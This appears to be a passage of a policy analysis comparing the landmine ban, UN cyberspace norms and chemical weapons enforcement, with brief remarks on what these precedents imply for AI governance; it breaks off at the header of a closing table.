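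The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997 under rules that favoured a strong treaty. Only governments that had endorsed the Brussels Declaration could vote, and they could settle disagreements by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception covering Korea and another for anti-personnel mines inside mixed weapon systems. The other delegations rejected both, along with one state's proposal to let governments use mines under "exceptional circumstances". Diana, Princess of Wales, had died the day before the conference opened, which brought the negotiations extensive press attention. The South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, finished ahead of the three-week schedule.

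Members of the treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their minefields, with extensions for badly affected countries, and they cannot attach reservations. Some negotiators wanted to verify compliance through inspections like those in arms control treaties, while the ICRC argued that a clear rule mattered more and that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans without inspectors. The history of the Geneva Protocol only partly supports that argument. The negotiators settled on compulsory reports and possible fact-finding missions.

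The campaign then set up its own monitoring. More than eighty researchers collected information in over 100 countries for Landmine Monitor (1999), the first of the campaign's yearly reports.

### Counting the adopters

Published totals of the states that joined or backed the treaty differ because authors count different acts. A declaration of support has no legal force. A state that signs must not defeat the treaty's purpose, and one that ratifies is fully bound. A state that never signed can become fully bound in one step by acceding.

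| Date | Declared support for a ban | Signed the treaty | Ratified or acceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | over 40 | | |
| October 1996 | about 50 | | |
| May 1997 | 60 | | |
| June 1997 | 97 | | |
| 5 December 1997 | | 122 | 3 |
| 27 April 1998 | | 124 | 11 |
| 16 September 1998 | | 130 | 40 |
| 31 March 1999 | | 133 | 71 |

The figure of 60 comes from Finnemore and Sikkink, and the other counts of declared support come from Maslen and Herby. The dated list of members in Landmine Monitor (2014) resolves most of the disagreements about signatures. In Ottawa, 121 governments signed on 3 and 4 December. Kenya signed on 5 December, bringing the total to the 122 that the United Nations disarmament office's page *Joining the Mine Ban Convention* gives for Ottawa. Only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius had ratified the treaty by the end of 1997. The 124 ratifications that Finnemore and Sikkink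 report for that December match the number of signatures the following spring. Williams's total of 135 signatures in 1999 includes Macedonia and Equatorial Guinea, which acceded without signing.

The evidence better supports Finnemore and Sikkink's larger claim that a cascade began once about sixty states supported a ban. Support grew by roughly ten governments in the seven months before May 1997 and by 37 in less than two months after that. It then levelled off, with only eleven more signatures in the fifteen months after the Ottawa ceremony. Ratification was also quick, with the required 40 states, about a fifth of the world's total, ratifying within ten months.

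But these counts are too far apart to show that 60 was the threshold, and they mix statements of support with signatures on a declaration. The Brussels conference also asked everyone for an answer in the same week, which would have produced a jump in any case. Many governments outside the sixty were already interested, since 111 had sent delegates to Vienna in February. France and Britain, the two mine producers whose support Finnemore and Sikkink think may have mattered most, had both just elected new governments, so domestic politics may explain their decisions just as well as the example of other states does.

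### How campaigners changed the argument

*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price 1998) treats the campaign as a hard case for theories about norms, because governments normally decide for themselves which weapons they need. It seeks to explain how private groups taught governments to see their security interests differently.

The coalition was a transnational network that brought evidence from minefields to governments and connected campaigners in countries that made mines with campaigners in countries affected by them. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, counts strategic partnerships among the key ingredients of such campaigns, along with ample resources, uncertainty about policy and an issue that campaigners can reframe.

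Price also attributes the campaign's success to grafting. Campaigners argued that a ban followed from two rules armies already accepted: soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause unnecessary suffering. They also drew on the taboo against chemical weapons. The treaty's preamble cites both rules, and its first draft borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments accepted this reasoning only up to a point. Austria's first draft prohibited mines because they were "deemed to be excessively injurious", which implied that armies had been breaking the law for decades. Austria removed the phrase after some governments objected.

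Armies had long treated mines as ordinary equipment, so critics had to show why anyone should give them up. Campaigners also shifted this burden of proof, by demanding that governments explain in public why they should keep them. In 1996 the ICRC strengthened this demand with a study of wars since 1940. *Anti-Personnel Landmines* found that armies had rarely used mines lawfully, and that mines had little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities. Officers from eight countries unanimously endorsed these conclusions, though the ICRC had convened their meeting and favoured a ban. From then on, a government that wanted to keep its mines had to say where it needed them, as the United States did over Korea.

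### What the hold-outs did

The mine trade changed most. By early 1999 all five big military powers outside the treaty had renounced exports, although Russia and China did so only for mines that lack self-destruct mechanisms or that detectors cannot find. Landmine Monitor found no significant shipments between countries in 1998. The treaty cannot have caused this, because the last major shipments were about four years earlier and the United States had stopped exporting in 1992. Early campaigning may have helped, and demand may have been low because armies were well supplied, with more than 250 million mines in the arsenals of 108 countries.

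The five gave up less on production. The number of countries producing mines had fallen from 54 to 16, but all five were among the 16. The United States had made no mines for two years but had not promised to stop for good, and Russia had banned production of blast mines, the most common type. China still held about 110 million mines, Russia 60 to 70 million, the United States 11 million and India 4 to 5 million.

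None of the five appears on Landmine Monitor's list of likely users between December 1997 and March 1999. This is weak evidence of restraint, because none of them was fighting a large land war, and India and Pakistan later mined their common border during the crisis of 2001–02. Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had signed the treaty but apparently still laid mines in 1998. The campaign condemned them by name, but its member charities could do no more than embarrass them.

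In public, the hold-outs mostly accepted the goal but postponed it. China supported "the ultimate objective of comprehensive prohibition", India spoke of eventual elimination, and Russia said it was willing to join in the foreseeable future. The United States announced in 1998 that it would sign in 2006 if it could develop alternatives, but it had still not joined when Landmine Monitor (2022) listed the treaty's members. These promises required little of the hold-outs, but by making them they conceded that mines should be eliminated.

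### Whether states gave up anything they needed

The campaign's evidence suggested that mines hardly ever affected the outcome of a war. Sceptics can argue that, if so, governments lost little by banning them, and the treaty is weak evidence that norms can restrain a state from doing something it wants to do. The membership in 1999 partly fits this argument, since South Korea, Israel, Turkey and Finland, which all had reasons to worry about a land war, stayed out.

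Yet governments in Oslo acted as if mines had some value. Some asked for exceptions or a transition period, and some wanted the treaty to require more than 40 ratifications because they thought giving up mines had serious security implications. Eight of the twelve biggest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years signed and stopped production. Of the 36 former producers that signed, 17 had not restricted production beforehand, so for them the treaty did more than confirm existing policy. Members also destroyed mines they could have kept, and the ICRC later put the number destroyed since the ban at over 45 million.

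The objection is strongest on timing. Mines are most valuable to an army that expects a land invasion, and few European governments expected one after the Cold War. The argument for mines returned when governments began to fear invasion again. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025) reports that five treaty members that gave notice of withdrawal in 2025 cited national security and military necessity. The campaign therefore shows that outsiders can persuade governments to give up a weapon they value moderately, but it is much weaker evidence that outsiders could do the same for a technology governments believe they need.

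### Consensus or a treaty among the willing

By negotiating outside the CCW, the pro-ban states quickly got a clear rule, but the largest armies did not join. Australia had warned during the negotiations that the result might be a "permanent partial solution". The CCW's weaker protocol covered some states that the ban did not. Because of its new restrictions, China was due to stop making the Type 72, one of the mines deminers found most often, and Russia destroyed 500,000 mines that did not comply. Maslen and Herby regard the protocol as the absolute minimum for states that still use mines. The campaign, however, opposed a separate ban on exports that some governments proposed in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body, because it feared that a limited rule would undercut the total ban.

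A landmine treaty was worth having even if some countries refused to join, because a field that deminers clear in Mozambique is safe to farm whatever the United States does. An agreement to give up AI-enabled manipulation would also help without full membership, since each government that gives it up spares the people it would have targeted. A ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models would depend on every country joining. If one developer in a non-member country publishes such a model, people everywhere can download it, including in member countries.

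## United Nations norms for states in cyberspace, 1998–2026

Unlike the landmine campaigners, governments discussing cyberspace at the United Nations have mostly stayed in forums where any state can block a decision. This kept the United States, Russia and China in the talks, but the eleven norms they produced are voluntary. States have reaffirmed those norms several times since 2015, while some have kept attacking each other's power grids and satellite links.

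### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia raised the subject in 1998 with a draft resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Russia wanted binding rules from early on, while some other states preferred "soft law", meaning standards without legal force. PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, a Russian account, describes this disagreement as one of the most heated in the talks that followed.

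From 2004 the UN gave the work to Groups of Governmental Experts. Governments nominated between fifteen and twenty-five people to each group, who met in private for about two years and issued a report only if they all agreed. Four of the six groups issued reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021 (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). The 2013 group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2015 group, which included American, Russian and Chinese experts, wrote the eleven norms, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus.

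The best-known norm concerns critical infrastructure, the systems the public depends on, such as power grids, hospitals and water supplies. A state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages such systems or stops them from serving the public. But the norm covers only activity contrary to the state's "obligations under international law". The laws of war may permit an attack on a power station that supplies an army, and governments disagree about which peacetime operations the law forbids. A government can therefore endorse the norm and still argue that a particular attack did not breach it.

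Another norm is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The word "knowingly" lets a government plead ignorance of the hackers it hosts. A third norm protects computer emergency response teams, the technicians who deal with cyber incidents, much as the Geneva Conventions protect medics. States should not attack another country's teams or use their own to attack others. Under most of the remaining norms, states should cooperate, for example by answering requests for help and reporting software flaws.

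The norms stayed voluntary partly because an expert group could not make law and needed every member's agreement. The United States and its allies held that existing law already bound states and that a treaty would be hard to verify. Supporters of a treaty also endorsed the norms, because they could accept them as a start. In a debate on 21 July 2026, Cuba still called them an intermediate step, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

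### The breakdown of 2017 and the rival processes

The next expert group tried to specify how international law applies, including the right of self-defence and the laws of war. The Cuban expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert, Michele Markoff, answered that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to think they could act without limits. The group ended in June 2017 without a report.

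In December 2018 the General Assembly set up two processes to do much the same work. A Russian resolution created a working group open to every UN member, and an American one created another closed expert group. The Russian text passed by 119 votes to 46 and the American text by 138 to 12. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 must have voted for both. Most of these governments evidently cared more about keeping the talks going than about the rivalry.

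Both processes reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. The expert group also added guidance on applying each one. A second open working group then met from 2021 to July 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Its final report contains no new norms but creates a permanent UN body on cyber security, the Global Mechanism. Neither the United States nor Russia blocked the report, but according to Digital Watch, the United States dissociated itself from passages on gender and development goals at the closing session, and Russia complained that the report favoured carrying out old norms over writing new ones.

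### Old norms or a new treaty

The complaint is part of a dispute as old as the talks. The Russian Federation (2024) told the working group that a universal binding treaty is "the only manner to ensure exclusively peaceful use" of digital technology. Russia and several partners have offered a draft concept for one. Cuba gave the fullest argument in July 2026, saying that voluntary norms depend on political will and that the yearly rise in attacks shows they are not enough. It added that many states had no seat in the expert groups that wrote the norms, and it wants a treaty with permanent monitoring. Iran argued that attacks on its own infrastructure had exposed gaps, such as the lack of any norm on the responsibility of private companies.

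Most governments see no need for a new treaty. The European Union pointed out that the norms exist alongside international law, which already binds states and prohibits coercive interference in another country's affairs, including by ransomware. Israel said that states do not agree on the key concepts and that negotiating a treaty would waste diplomatic effort. Many Western governments also suspect that Russia's preferred term, "information security", covers what people say online as well as the security of computers, so a treaty could be used to justify censorship.

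Pacific island states had a more practical objection. Tonga, whose national health information system had been hit by ransomware, said that drafting new language took time away from helping states apply the existing language. Kiribati had only begun to identify its critical infrastructure and had few officials to send to negotiations, but it did not rule out new norms later.

Ukraine replied to states calling for a treaty that the UN Charter is legally binding and Russia had breached it anyway. This shows only that being legally binding is not enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention also relied on inspectors, which a cyber treaty could hardly do. Malicious code takes up no physical space and can be copied in seconds, and a government that opened its networks to inspectors would expose its own secrets.

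Each position also suits those who hold it. Russia's mission to the United Nations has called it premature to focus on checking compliance with voluntary rules while no binding agreement exists. Waiting for a treaty would spare Russia scrutiny for as long as the talks lasted, which could be decades. The United States and its allies have some of the strongest offensive cyber forces, and voluntary norms leave them more freedom to use them than a treaty would.

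Brazil, Thailand and Armenia are among the states that think they can apply the existing norms and also add new ones. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that Western and like-minded governments wanted to leave any decision on new norms to the permanent body. The dispute has now moved there.

### Who did it, and who objected

Other governments can react to a violation only if they know who committed it. Attribution, or tracing a cyber attack to those responsible, usually starts with technical clues. Investigators compare the code, the servers it contacted and the hours the operators worked with those of earlier attacks. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages, which they rarely publish. Ministers then make the political choice of whether to name a culprit.

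Attackers can plant false clues, so one of the eleven norms is that states should consider all relevant information after an incident. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, for example, left code that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. The EU told the July 2026 meeting that national cyber agencies, police and intelligence analysts pool what they know, and that the 27 member governments then choose a response in proportion to the scale, duration and sophistication of the attack. No international court or agency routinely settles disputed attributions, so an accused government can call the charge political.

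Three cases show how reactions have changed:

- **Ukraine's power grid.** In December 2015, five months after the UN published the norms, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. Ukraine blamed Russia. The EU imposed sanctions on a Russian military intelligence unit over this and other attacks in July 2020, and the United States charged six of its officers that October.
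- **The Viasat satellite network.** On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, an attack disabled satellite modems there and across Europe. Operators in Germany lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. The EU, the United States, Britain and others blamed Russia on 10 May, less than eleven weeks later.
- **Albania's public services.** In July 2022 attackers took Albanian government websites and online services offline. Albania blamed Iran, which denied it, and in September cut off diplomatic relations. The United States put sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry two days later.

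Governments thus became much quicker to react, and Albania's response was an unusually large sacrifice for a small state. But the governments that react are mostly the accused state's rivals. On 13 July 2026, for example, Romania, other EU members and their allies condemned hostile activity by groups that they said Russia controls. *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), links to an account of the EU's biggest package of cyber sanctions, which was also aimed at Russia. Large states outside the Western alliances seldom join such condemnations.

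States accused of violating the norms also invoke them against other states. At the July meeting, Russia called Ukraine the most brazen violator of the framework, and Iran accused the United States and Israel of attacking its civilian services. Neither state argued that such attacks are acceptable, so neither disputed the norm itself.

States also prepare attacks that they may never carry out. Meyer notes that states apparently often place malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems, and concludes that they have often broken the norms. In February 2024 American agencies and several allies said that Chinese state hackers had entered American energy, water, transport and communications networks, in some cases at least five years earlier, so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. The *New York Times* had reported in 2019 that the United States was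 placing code in Russia's grid. The infrastructure norm covers damage and impairment, so code that does nothing until a war begins arguably complies with it, much as the use of gas cylinders arguably complied with the Hague declaration.

### The Xi–Obama agreement

The clearest apparent success for a cyber norm came from outside the UN. For years American companies had complained that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced a long series of thefts to a unit of the Chinese army, and in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of its officers. By August 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. China sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate before President Xi Jinping's state visit.

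Xi and President Barack Obama announced the result on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year, set up a hotline and discuss further norms. Both welcomed the UN expert report of that July. The agreement did not restrict spying for national security, so it would not have covered the theft of millions of American government personnel files, which was discovered earlier that year and widely blamed on China.

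China had not publicly accepted this American distinction before. The rule spread quickly. Britain reached a similar understanding with China in October, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the same rule in November.

In June 2016 FireEye, the security firm that by then owned Mandiant, published a study of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. The number of networks they were breaking into had fallen by roughly 90 per cent in about two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi and Obama met, which makes it harder to credit the agreement.

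One rival explanation is that pressure caused the decline, which began soon after the indictments. The agreement itself followed the threat of sanctions. Another is that Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption, which would have restrained officers who stole secrets for private clients. Cyber spying also seems to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled and harder to detect, so part of the apparent decline may be spying that FireEye missed. These explanations could all be true, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. The agreement may have confirmed a change that was already under way.

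The restraint did not last. By late 2018 security firms were reporting more Chinese intrusions into Western companies, and a senior official of the US National Security Agency said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets through companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Britain, Australia and other allies supported the accusation, which China denied. By then the United States and China were fighting a trade war, and American tariffs had already hit many of the companies that sanctions had once threatened. If China had kept to the agreement in the hope of better relations, it now had less reason to do so. A more sceptical reading is that the hackers resumed their intrusions once the reorganisation was finished.

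### Scoring the norms

| Sign of strength | Norm on critical infrastructure | Norm against commercial cyber-espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Stated acceptance | High: repeated UN consensus since 2015 | High in 2015, when China and the G20 adopted it |
| Compliance | Poor among states with strong cyber forces | Better in 2015–16, then worse |
| Implementation in law and practice | Growing but uneven, and mostly defensive | Talks and a hotline, with no outside checks |
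| Reaction of others to violations | Faster since 2020, mostly from rivals | Criminal charges and allied statements in 2018 |

Stated acceptance of the infrastructure norm is slightly weaker than it appears, since Cuba denies that the expert groups' norms are universally accepted. Compliance is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and rejected.

Implementation has improved most. The EU published a paper in 2026 on the laws and agencies it uses to apply each norm. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has its own checklist, Ghana has identified thirteen sectors of critical infrastructure, and a new Canadian law requires operators in finance, telecommunications and energy to report incidents within 72 hours. Nearly all of this is defence, which governments have good reason to build even without the norms. Rules that stop a country's own military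 hackers from attacking foreign power grids would be much better evidence that the norms affect behaviour, but governments say little about such rules. In July 2025, UN members could not agree on a voluntary checklist of practical steps.

### A permanent body that decides by consensus

The Global Mechanism holds yearly plenary sessions and has two thematic groups. It works in five-year cycles, each followed by a review conference that can change how the body works but does not decide whether it continues. At its organisational session in March 2026, members failed to agree on an agenda. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* recounts that Iran and Russia wanted the agenda's wording to match one paragraph of the mandate more closely, and that the EU and Canada refused. Iran later cited that paragraph as an instruction to develop new norms.

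The first substantive plenary met in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026 under Egriselda López of El Salvador and adopted a two-year agenda on its opening day. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to attend, many of which run networks or research attacks. A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. López told delegates that she had consulted the eight objecting states and that none had changed its mind, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening. Defenders of the procedure reply that all members agreed to it and that the talks are between governments. Italy worked around the exclusions by drawing on contributions from four organisations that Russia had blocked.

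The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt will lead the group on emerging threats and technologies that affect critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the other, on helping states build the skills and institutions they need, as UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* sets out. The chair has arranged a pool of experts to advise them. The groups are informal and cannot adopt norms themselves.

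Because the process is now permanent, delegates no longer have to negotiate what will replace it, and they can take up new technologies as these appear. They can also compare what a government promised one year with what it did by the next. But earlier groups often agreed only because their mandate was about to expire, and without that deadline, a state that dislikes a proposal can put off agreeing to it.

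The consensus rule makes new norms unlikely in the first cycle, because any state, including Russia, the United States, Cuba and Israel, can block a text. Leaving the forum, as the landmine campaigners did, would help little, because the states with the strongest cyber forces would be among those that stayed out. Guidance on how the existing norms apply to ransomware or hospitals has better prospects, because the Western camp could describe it as carrying out those norms and the other camp could describe it as developing them.

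States also disagree about whether AI needs new norms. China put AI first on its list of subjects for new norms in July 2026 and asked for safeguards around the most advanced models. Switzerland wanted to discuss AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure under the existing norms instead. Brazil gave a reason that might work when it said the norms have lasted because they describe actions and do not mention particular technologies. On that reading, an AI agent that attacks a hospital for a government already breaches the norms. States could say so without agreeing on anything new, which would be the simplest form of grafting.

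It would not reach far beyond cyber attacks. López also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, but some delegations want the two processes not to duplicate each other. The eleven norms are also addressed to states. They could support an expectation that governments keep AI agents away from foreign power grids, but they contain no standard for a company deciding whether to publish a model.

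## How old weapons bans were broken, 2012–2026

Governments accused of breaking a cyber norm usually deny it, and outsiders often struggle to prove them wrong. Defections, meaning breaches of a norm or formal exits from the agreement that contains it, have been more visible with the bans on chemical weapons and landmines. Syria gassed its own people for years while denying it, and Russia is accused of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Five European governments said openly that they wanted landmines back, gave notice and left the treaty banning them.

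### Syria and the power to name the attacker

In July 2012 a Syrian government spokesman said that the country had chemical weapons and would use them only against foreign attackers. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. President Obama warned a month later that using them would cross a red line.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, while other counts were in the hundreds. United Nations inspectors, already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, confirmed the sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired it, and Syria blamed the rebels. Britain's parliament voted against a military strike, and Obama asked Congress to approve one. Before Congress could vote, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would join the Chemical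 Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile. By June 2014, ships had removed the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared.

The threat of force had achieved more in ten months than governments had managed against Iraq in the 1980s, but chemical attacks in Syria continued. From April 2014 helicopters dropped chlorine, which Syria could legally hold for treating water. In April 2017 sarin killed more than eighty people in Khan Shaykhun, so Syria had either hidden some of its stock or made more. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, later counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government.

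For most of this period the main dispute was over who could name the attacker. The OPCW, which carries out the Convention's inspections, had a fact-finding mission that could establish only whether an attack had taken place. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed three attempts to extend the team's mandate in October and November 2017, and the team then closed.

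OPCW members can decide by a two-thirds majority, and none has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation the power to name attackers, over Russia's objection that only the Security Council could do so. The landmine campaigners had avoided a veto by leaving the forum where it applied. This time, governments moved the task of naming attackers to a body that Russia and Syria already belonged to, so both remained bound by the result. The team set up to do this work published its first report in April 2020, blaming the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. A later report blamed it for the 2018 chlorine attack on Douma, which killed 43 people.

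The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun, and joined Britain and France in further strikes after Douma. In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such suspension of any member. These reactions were much stronger than those Iraq had faced. Yet the Syrian government used chlorine again within a year of the first strike and never admitted to any attack. After it fell in December 2024, the new authorities let OPCW inspectors search for what it had hidden.

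Others used chemical weapons in the same years. North Korean agents were widely blamed for killing Kim Jong Un's half-brother with the nerve agent VX at a Malaysian airport in 2017. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with Novichok, another nerve agent, and more than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats. Both governments denied involvement. These cases are weak evidence that Syria's example spread, because secret services had poisoned people long before, and assassination is very different from gassing a suburb. OPCW members responded to Salisbury by adding Novichok agents to the Convention's schedules in 2019, the first addition since the treaty took effect.

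### Toxic chemicals in Ukraine

The allegations in Ukraine mostly concern tear gas, which the Convention forbids in war. Ukraine and its allies say that Russian drones drop gas grenades into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where shells and other drones can kill them. In December 2023 a Russian marine brigade described doing this on its own social media channel. At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts examined samples from the front, and in November 2024 they reported that a grenade and soil from a trench contained CS, a common tear gas. By June 2025 they had issued two more reports with similar findings. None of the reports identified who used the gas, because that was outside the experts' mandate.

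In May 2024 the American government accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. German and Dutch intelligence agencies said the same in July 2025 and called the practice widespread. By then Ukraine had counted about 9,000 uses of chemicals and linked them to at least three deaths. That number is small because the gas serves mainly to expose soldiers to other weapons.

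Russia denies the charge and makes the same one against Ukraine. In November 2026 its deputy envoy to the OPCW, Azar Dzhioev, said that the accusers offered no convincing evidence and falsified facts, according to Life.ru's *Россия обвинила ряд стран в фальсификации фактов в ОЗХО* (2026). Фенин's *Следствие везли* (2026), in the newspaper Izvestia, reported that Moscow planned to present material on Ukrainian use of toxic substances that month and hoped OPCW experts would visit in 2027. In making these complaints, Russia treats the rule as valid and the OPCW as the right body to apply it, and it does not argue that tear gas is lawful in battle.

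Penalties have come mostly from Ukraine's allies. The United States sanctioned Russian military units and companies in May 2024. Britain sanctioned Russia's chemical defence troops and their commander, Igor Kirillov, that October, and the European Union sanctioned military bodies in 2025. A bomb killed Kirillov in Moscow in December 2024, the day after Ukraine charged him over the gas attacks, and Ukrainian officials told reporters that their security service had planted it.

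A wider group of states has also kept Russia off the OPCW's Executive Council, where it had sat from the start until it lost an election in 2023. On 24 November 2026 it failed to win a seat for the fourth year running, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111 (Pressorg24, *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*). Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military and political interests now held over a third of the seats (Теляшев, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). The Council needs a two-thirds majority for decisions of substance, so such a bloc could block them if it voted together. But Western allies are far too few to supply 117 votes, so many governments that have imposed no sanctions on Russia must also have voted against it, with almost no consequences for themselves.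 Russia remains a full member of the OPCW, and 46 governments still wanted it on the Council.

### Five governments leave the mine treaty

No government accused of using gas since 2012 has claimed a right to use it. But some members of the mine ban treaty claimed a right to mines, and they left the treaty within eight weeks of one another.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The United States announces that it will send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |
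| March 2025 | Ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommend leaving |
| April 2025 | Finland's prime minister announces that Finland will leave too |
| 27 June 2025 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania give six months' notice |
| July 2025 | Finland gives notice; Ukraine tells other members that it is suspending the treaty |
| 20 August 2025 | Poland gives notice |
| 27 December 2025 | The three Baltic exits take effect |
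| 10 January 2026 | Finland's exit takes effect |
| 20 February 2026 | Poland's exit takes effect |

Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls the five withdrawals the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty allowed them because the five countries gave notice and were not at war. A member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends, so Ukraine instead claimed to have suspended its obligations, a step the treaty does not provide for. Members had promised to give up mines "under any circumstances". A speaker at the launch of the campaign's 2025 monitoring report said this wording came directly from the Chemical Weapons Convention (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025, automatic transcript).

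At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, the other members expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals but flatly rejected Ukraine's claim that it could suspend the treaty. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American states, found "regret" too weak. Some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns and others denied that mines had any military value that could justify the harm they do, but nobody proposed penalties.

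Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to make mines, and that Finland intends to buy a million from domestic producers for €100 million. Finland destroyed about that many after it joined the treaty in 2012. Accounts of the timetable conflict. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *芬兰拟采购百万枚杀伤人员地雷* (2026), from a Russian state agency, reports that production will begin in 2028, while The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026) reports that the restocking will be finished by that year.

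Armies are also laying mines. Russia and Myanmar, which never joined the mine ban treaty, used them extensively, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). UN News (2025) reported signs that Ukraine laid new ones in 2024 and 2025, some apparently from drones. Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member of the treaty, of mining their disputed border in 2025, which Cambodia denied.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use surely contributed, but the five withdrawals cannot have, because all five states were bound by the treaty until the last days of the year and had not laid any mines. Any casualties the withdrawals lead to will come years from now. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a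 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria. Old explosives did much of the damage in Syria, where casualties rose by more than half as people returned to mined land after the war. That rise accounts for about four-fifths of the net worldwide increase from 2024, when the total was 6,270.

### Copying or a common cause

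When several governments break with a norm in quick succession, they may be copying one another or reacting to the same event. If they are copying one another, states that face no particular danger should start to break with the norm too. If they are reacting to a shared threat, only the states that face it should do so.

All five states border Russia, and all five gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* (2026), a study of the Finnish decision by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), supports this explanation. It puts most weight on new judgements of Russian strategy and tactics that drew on the war in Ukraine, though it also lists political shifts in Finland and the United States and Finland's demographic and economic conditions among the causes.

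The five acted within weeks of each other, three years after Russia invaded in February 2022, so the threat alone does not explain the timing. Four announced the decision in a joint statement, and Finland followed two weeks later, although Finnish officials had been debating an exit since late 2024. Acting together spread the diplomatic criticism over several governments. In Granovetter's terms, each may have had a threshold that it would not have crossed alone. This coordination differs from copying because the governments consulted each other before any of them acted.

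The threat from Russia was not enough to make a state leave the treaty. Norway borders Russia and belongs to the same military alliance as the five states that left, but it announced in 2025 that it would stay. It had also hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty, so leaving would have meant giving up a norm its diplomats had long been associated with.

No member outside the region had left by December 2026. The treaty had 166 members before the five exits and 162 in June 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). The exits alone would have left 161, so at least one state must have joined. It was probably Lebanon. The UN's human rights chief praised its decision to join, citing the serious threats it faces. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) also gives 162 members in December.

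The United States loosened its policy on mines in the same period. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let commanders use mines anywhere in the world if the mines deactivate themselves after a time. But American policy on mines has tended to change with the president. The first Trump administration made a similar change in 2020, long before any country left the treaty, and the Biden administration reversed it in 2022.

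A common threat therefore explains which countries left, and coordination among neighbours helps explain why they left when they did. Their example has not led other countries to leave so far, though two years is a short time to judge by. The next government that wants to leave will have five precedents and will know that other states are likely to do no more than express regret.

### What had weakened by December 2026

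| Sign of strength | Ban on chemical weapons | Ban on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
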